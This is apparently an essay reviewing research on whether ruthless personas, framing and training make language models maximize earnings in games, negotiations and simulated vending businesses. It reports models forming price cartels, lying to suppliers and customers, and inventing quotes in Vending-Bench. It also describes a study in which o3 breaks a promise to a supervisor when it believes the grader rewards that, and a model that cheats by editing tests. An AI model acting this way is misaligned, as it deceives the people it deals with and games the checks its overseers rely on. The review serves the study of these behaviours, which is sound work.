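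The paper concludes that framing and control vectors move models toward maximizing more reliably than personas do, which is fair for the personas it tested. However, "you are a rationally optimizing agent" is also a very short persona, and the control vector is an amplified version of its effect. The important difference may be that this line describes an objective, which a secretary's biography doesn't do.

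In the dictator game, a model can double its payoff by giving nothing instead of half, which takes no strategy. Cook and colleagues also tried a harder problem, in which the model looks for work and decides whether to accept a permanent job at a given daily wage or keep collecting unemployment benefit and wait for a better offer. The prompt told it to maximize its lifetime income. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which can never maximize that income. Larger models tended to make this mistake less often, although the reasoning versions of Phi 4 made it more often than the ordinary one. Steering the models was also less effective here than in the dictator game.

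### What stronger models earn

If models lose money through mistakes like these, a better model should earn more with the same prompt. Liang and Xu (2026) tested this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The right quantity enlarges the surplus, so the two sides can gain together as well as at each other's expense. The agents had no personas and were told to reject contracts that would lose them money.

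| Tier, each model playing a copy of itself | Share of the possible surplus created | Negotiations ending in a loss for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship (such as GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle (such as GPT-5-mini) | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Older (such as GPT-4o-mini) | 91.0% | 19.2% |

GPT-4o-mini did worst, with one side accepting a loss in 36% of its negotiations. The MIT tournament used this model throughout, so its prompts were given to a bargainer that often can't tell a good contract from a bad one. That may help explain why the winning prompt, which made the agent work out its goals and limits before bargaining, did so well. Liang and Xu also cite a 2025 study by Zhu and others, who warn of odd behavior and financial losses when agents bargain in consumer markets.

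When models of unequal strength from the same company met, the stronger one took more of the surplus. GPT-5.2 kept 65%, an average of $931, when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 48%, an average of $680, when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also held out about 0.4 rounds longer. Claude Opus had a similar advantage over Haiku in Project Deal.

Strength predicted the winner less well when the models came from different companies. The next table shows the average share of the surplus each flagship kept against the other two. The buyer's figure for Qwen3-Max is calculated from the individual pairings.

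| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while Qwen, as a seller, tended to add a modest margin to its costs. This fits the idea that an extreme opening moves the price, and Gemini opened this way without a ruthless prompt. But with only three models, the effect of the openings can't be separated from the effects of the models' other differences.

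Liang and Xu also found that earnings are affected by the discount factors in the prompt, which set how much each agent should mind delay. At 0.9, a profit loses 10% of its value with each extra round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. Both agents know both numbers. When the buyer was patient and the seller wasn't, buyers took 71% of the surplus on average, and in the reverse case they took 40%. Even so, patience and the other variables in the design together explained only 15% of the variation in how the models divided the surplus when playing copies of themselves.

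A firm can give its agent a discount factor that doesn't match its real cost of delay. For sellers whose real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most on average when the prompt said 0.9. Buyers sometimes gained by pretending to be less patient. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 as a buyer when the prompt said 0.7 and the real factor was 0.9. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gains. Still, unlike an instruction to "be ruthless", the discount factor is part of the payoff formula, so the model can use it in calculations.

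### Models that reason their way to greed

Stronger reasoning can make a model more selfish without any persona. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played single-round games 100 times. The public goods game works like the contribution game that Willis and colleagues used, with four players and a pot that doubles.

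| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Not cooperating earns the most in a single round, so the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google came much closer to maximizing their earnings. Their drop in cooperation was far larger than the 15-point drop that selfish personas caused in GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was playing a repeated game. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek's ordinary model was already selfish in the prisoner's dilemma.

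Prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps had a similar effect. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps. But the model wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the drop in cooperation may therefore come from a goal stated in the steps rather than from the reasoning itself.

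In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less over time. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

Those totals seem to leave out the points that players kept. Contributing only doubles the points, so if kept points were counted, a group that contributed nothing would have at least half as much as one that contributed everything. The o1 groups would then have had about 60% as much as the GPT-4o groups. That is still a large loss, and it happened because each player did what earned the most points in a single round. Li and Shirado tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and a model that reasons better might account for how free-riding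 in one round lowers contributions in later rounds.

### Misconduct that makes money

Reasoning models can also cooperate at someone else's expense. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated market with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Each model was instructed to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session" and told that it was an execution algorithm whose risk checks were someone else's job. The models could also message each other privately. The paper reports that every model tested used these messages to form cartels, although no prompt had suggested it. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the best trades.

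OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each game for illegality from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71% and GPT-4o in 23%. These scores measure collusion, and the study doesn't compare profits with and without the chat channel. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller claimed that the cartel had raised prices from 66 to 83, which would be very profitable if true, but a DeepSeek seller proposed a minimum price of 66, only 1 above its cost of 65. Some of the incriminating examples are agreements between one buyer and one seller on what to bid and ask, which is close to ordinary haggling.

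In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. It orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and handles complaints. The score is the final balance averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. In a version called the Arena, several models compete at the same location.

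Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a goal, but it acted as people expect a ruthless persona to act. Inc. reports that in February 2026 the model turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,017, 46% more than the $5,478 earned by Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs found that it had colluded on prices, exploited a competitor in a desperate situation, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Claude World reports that avoiding refunds saved it hundreds of dollars and that a lie to a supplier brought a 40% price cut.

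The refunds can explain only part of the model's success, because they saved it a few hundred dollars and it led Gemini by about $2,500. A 40% cut in the price of stock could be worth much more, but that depends on how much the model bought and whether an honest bargainer could have got the same discount.

By the summer, both the misconduct and the balances had grown. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena, where they could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once identified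 price fixing as a possible violation of US antitrust law but later moved toward similar schemes.

One of Sol's betrayals shows how the incentive works. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of its rivals' sales. Undercutting them pays while they keep their promise, but is a poor move if they respond with a price war. Sol still finished behind Opus 5.

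Other results make the link between misconduct and profit less clear. GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7. It joined price cartels, but it refunded every customer and quoted rival prices honestly to its suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Distill Intelligence nevertheless reported in a summary that Fable 5 underperformed.

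Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it still fixed prices, but less often, and had stopped lying about refunds. Its honesty could have reduced its earnings, but so could memory loss. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often, so it may have forgotten more. Andon Labs could measure how much the misconduct itself earns by running the same model again with automatic refunds and verified supplier quotes, then comparing the final balances.

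## Why tone and earnings come apart, and what that says about maximization

Without a persona, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and fixed prices in the vending simulation, and it made a large profit. GPT-4o closed almost no deals when told to be very selfish and very harsh. At least five explanations could account for a persona that makes a model sound ruthless without raising its earnings, and they lead to different predictions.

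| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model imitates ruthless characters from its training text | The tone changes in every task, and the moves change when the description implies a move, whether or not the move pays |
| Training for agreeableness resists the role | The model plays a milder character than the prompt describes, especially when the character is selfish or deceitful |
| Hostile words set off a general reaction | Different models react alike, and a neutral wording of the same disposition has little effect |
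| The model can't work out the profitable move | It makes the same mistakes without the persona, and facts about the payoffs help more than a character does |
| Opponents punish hostility | Earnings fall only when the other side can react |

Several of these can be true at once, and different games seem to need different explanations.

### Retaliation, refusal and hostile words

Punishment explains the losses in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat reacts only to moves, so an aggressive strategy loses points against it even when it is worded politely. Punishment explains less in price bargaining. Buyers refused angry sellers, but angry buyers lost deals by rejecting prices that were still falling.

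To separate the effect of tone from the effect of prices, a researcher could have one seller send the persona's messages with the baseline's prices, and another send the baseline's messages with the persona's prices. If the first seller lost more deals than the baseline, buyers would be reacting to the tone.

There is good evidence that hostile words set off a general reaction. Keluskar and colleagues measured how much of a programming team's conversation consisted of questions, disagreements and suggestions rather than acceptance of a teammate's proposals. Without a persona, the share was 44% for GPT-4o and Grok-3 and 68% for DeepSeek. With the hostile adjectives, it rose to 93–95% for all three. With the neutral paraphrase, it was 44% for Grok-3, 52% for GPT-4o and 89% for DeepSeek. All three models behaved alike only when the prompt contained the hostile words. Prompts about conscientiousness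 and openness didn't produce the same shift, so it isn't a reaction to just any personality prompt.

But the neutral paraphrase still reduced the number of deals in bargaining. In the research task, GPT-4o's teams recovered most of the milestones they had lost under the hostile wording, while Grok-3's and DeepSeek's teams recovered hardly any. So hostile vocabulary explains most of GPT-4o's decline but little of the other two models'.

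### Models that play villains badly

Training models to be helpful and honest might make it hard for them to play characters who are neither. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They told each model to perform as an expert actor and continue a scene, and a judge model deducted points for anything out of character.

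The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was from flawed but good people to egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily being malicious, and who most resemble the selfish player in these games. Letting models reason before they wrote didn't help the egoists, who averaged 2.74 without reasoning and 2.69 with it among models that offered both modes.

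In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers confront each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, and the supposedly manipulative queen revealed where a key was. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score, wrote a quieter contest in which each ruler probed the other for weaknesses. A negotiator that replaced manipulation with aggression would sound ruthless but bargain badly. The Art of the Deal agent made a similar mistake when it insulted the buyer and revealed its fallback.

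Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare any model before and after it. They point out that Claude models, which are known for such training, ranked low at playing villains. However, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest. The judge also deducted about as much for loyal paragons (3.43 points) as for manipulative egoists (3.42), although there is no obvious reason why safety training would discourage loyalty.

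Any resistance doesn't stop models from acting selfishly. Selfish personas sharply reduced giving in the dictator game, and disagreeable buyers in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* conceded almost nothing on their refunds. Training may make models worse at portraying a subtle schemer but still leave them able to keep money or refuse an offer.

### Facts about the game

Some models lose money because they don't understand which choices pay off. In auctions, explaining the payoffs improved bids, though the bidders' stated plans showed no better understanding. Zhu and colleagues found a similar benefit in a school-choice task, where four students each rank four schools. Under the rules, no student can do better than by ranking the schools honestly, but the models sometimes misreported their preferences. Telling them that a rejection only sends the application to the next school on the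 list cut the average ranking error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that asked them to plan through later rounds or think about the other students' beliefs made their choices worse overall.

A ruthless persona gives the model no such fact. An instruction to outsmart rivals may even encourage the kind of speculation that did harm here. But an inability to find the profitable move can't explain why the hostile prompt eliminated GPT-4o's deals, because the model had the same abilities without that prompt.

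Imitation fits the widest range of results, partly because it predicts little about earnings. It explains why GPT-3.5 followed a selfish persona more closely in the dictator game than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The hardest result for it to explain is that Qwen3 cooperated far more when the prompt called it selfish, unless the police story accounts for this.

### The character and the model that plays it

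Imitation is central to an older view of language models as role-players. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds) illustrates this view with the game of twenty questions. A human player first thinks of an object, but a model can say it has thought of one without having chosen anything, and only has to keep its answers consistent. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits the same clues.

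A ruthless seller's threat may be similar. When the model writes that $140 is its final price, it may not have decided at what point, if any, it will give in. Shanahan and his co-authors also reject the idea that a scheming entity uses these characters for its own ends. In their view, a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down". They were mainly describing models that had not yet been trained to be assistants.

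*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics, which govern how things move but have no goals. The characters the model simulates are like the things that move. According to the essay, they can have any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

A persona can play better than the model ordinarily does, but not better than the model could at its best. Suppose a model captures 40% of the surplus in ordinary bargaining and could capture 70% at its best. A persona might raise its share to 60% or reduce it to nothing, but could not raise it to 90%. Marks and colleagues likewise expect the model's abilities to limit how well it can carry out a persona's intentions.

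Whether a ruthless persona raises or lowers earnings would depend on how ruthless characters behave in the training text. *Simulators* points out that the people in that text rarely pursue their own goals optimally, and that the ambitious villain brought down by hubris is a predictable pattern in stories. A model that had learned this pattern well might make a ruthless trader overreach because ruthless traders do so in fiction.

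The essay also gives a more encouraging example, in which a Reddit user told a model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. Discussing the essay, the blog Astral Codex Ten explains that the model had at first been completing a text about the question rather than trying to answer it. The later prompt led to a better answer because it called for a text in which a clever AI responds.

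This is one anecdote from the GPT-3 era. Developers have since trained models to answer as well as they can by default, so a flattering description probably brings out less hidden ability.

The essay also gives the example of the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict moves from records of past play. Each record includes the score that the moves went on to earn, so a user can ask for moves that go with a high score, and the model can play well even if all the recorded play was random. Telling a model to be ruthless specifies a temperament rather than a score, so it helps only if the model associates that temperament with winning moves it can reproduce.

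### The optimistic argument

The role-play view suggests a reassuring argument about whether someone could turn a model into a dangerous maximizer just by typing a paragraph:

1. If a description could summon a maximizing policy, ruthless personas would earn more than the baseline.
2. Mostly, they don't.
3. So prompting produces a character and not an optimizer.

The first step depends on "ruthless" describing someone who maximizes earnings. The word could also describe someone competitive or hostile, and a model that played that character perfectly could earn less than the baseline. A better test would tell the model to play someone who is selfish, patient and very good at the game, and would use a game in which the baseline earns less than it could.

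The second step holds for aggressive instructions in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments and for hostile adjectives in bargaining. Project Deal found no detectable gain from aggression. But the "cutthroat" competitive persona in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* more than doubled the seller's gain over the control.

In that experiment, average selling prices varied nearly as much across the seven personas (43.6 to 56.0) as across the six models (40.1 to 55.1). For buyers, both ranges were about 6 wide. A user who typed the competitive persona would have made more money, even if it worked only by supplying a goal. So "mostly they don't" is a fair summary for hostile and aggressive prompts, but it's doubtful for competitive ones. That summary also rests on fewer results than it might seem to, because several experiments reported the models' choices but not their earnings.

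The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Ruthless personas could fail while other prompts succeed, and GPT-4 did find the most profitable price for a single seller when the prompt told it to maximize profit. A model can also optimize while playing a character, and if its shrewd trader finds the best moves, the effect on the other side is the same as if no character were involved.

We can still conclude, more narrowly, that describing a ruthless temperament is an unreliable way to make a model earn more. This makes people who write villainous prompts somewhat less worrying, but it offers little reassurance about people who give a capable model a clear goal and good information.

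### Weak prompts, high baselines and old models

One objection to the argument is that personas are a poor way to bring out any ability. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 questions, using 38 expert roles. The roles made little difference to the overall quality of the answers but changed their character considerably. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, they raised information-extraction scores by 0.65 points and lowered coding scores by the same amount.

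Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported more positive results in *Principled Personas*. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could reduce performance by almost 30 percentage points. A ruthless persona may contain many such details. For example, a love of outsmarting people doesn't help a bidder in a second-price auction.

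This objection is right, and it weakens the optimistic argument. If personas can't reliably bring out even a model's knowledge of mathematics or law, then a persona's failure to make a model maximize is weak evidence that the model can't.

Another objection is that baseline models may already play to maximize their earnings, so a persona has nothing to add. That is probably true of the strong models that bid within a few cents of their values in second-price auctions. But a high baseline can explain only why a persona brings no gain, not why hostile bargainers and aggressive strategies earned less than the baseline.

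The age of the models is a more serious problem. GPT-4o-mini can play a brilliant negotiator only as well as its own abilities allow, and a stronger model raises that limit for any character. Some researchers also chose weaker models on purpose. Zhu and colleagues wanted models that would make enough errors for better instructions to fix.

Being ruthless won't necessarily raise a newer model's earnings, though. *Simulators* notes that a better predictor is just as able to simulate a foolish character, so a stronger model might play a trader who ruins himself more convincingly. Aggressive strategies still earned less than cooperative ones when newer models wrote them, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's mildly aggressive ones did comparatively well. Stronger models may increasingly interpret "be aggressive" in ways that hurt their own scores less, which would narrow the gap without making the persona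 an advantage.

### Harm without profit

An agent that earns nothing can still harm everyone around it. Keluskar and colleagues ran a pilot in which they put one hostile agent in an otherwise ordinary team. The damage depended heavily on the agent's position. When it was the second member of a GPT-4o research team, the team's milestones fell from 10.5 to 4.2, but when it was the first member, the team still completed 9.7. In a Grok-3 programming team, a hostile second member cut milestones from 14.2 to 7.1, which was worse than the 10.9 that a completely hostile team achieved.

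Shanahan and his co-authors make a related point about agents that can send email or use other tools on the web. They write that once role-play has real effects, the difference between an agent that pretends to act for itself and one that really does "starts to look a little moot". A supplier who receives a false quote may lose money whether the model was pursuing profit or playing a liar. The earnings results therefore can't show that a ruthless persona is safe to use.

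### Maximizing learned in training

The optimistic argument also applies only to prompts. A model could learn to maximize something during training and then do it under any persona, or none. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a grader scores them, is the most likely source of this behavior because it rewards whatever gets a high score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because trying to please the grader and trying to do what the developers intend usually lead to the same behavior.

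They therefore created a conflict by training one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The documents for a second copy reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

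| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. The researchers also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and across 14 tasks the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to every kind of authority.

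This is good evidence that training can teach a model to pursue a score at the expense of what its developers want, but it comes from a single training run without any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Results with other models also support this conclusion. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests it was supposed to pass. Beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 15 and 2 points.

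The researchers trained these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in a prompt because a capable model might treat a stated belief as a test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted to see. Persona experiments face the same risk. A model told "you are ruthless" may insult a buyer because it expects a grader to reward staying in character. If so, a reward-seeking model would put staying in character ahead of getting a good price.

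The optimistic argument also depends on prompting and training being more separate than they are. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues built a model that favored the grader. They first prompted gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, then removed the instruction from the transcripts and trained the model on them. Without the prompt, the grader's supposed preference, as opposed to the users', shifted the trained model's coding style by 81 points, compared with 29 for the original model. The researchers suspect that this brief training taught surface patterns more than deep preferences, but behavior that began with a prompt had still become the model's default.

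A reward-seeking negotiator tries to please its grader, so it would drive a hard bargain only if it thought the grader scored profit. To test this with Højmark and colleagues' method, a researcher could teach one copy of a model that graders reward profit while users want fair deals, teach another copy the opposite, and have both negotiate over the chair. If the first copy earned much more, its beliefs about scoring would be affecting its bargaining. Adding a ruthless persona to both copies would then show whether the persona or the beliefs had the larger effect on the price.
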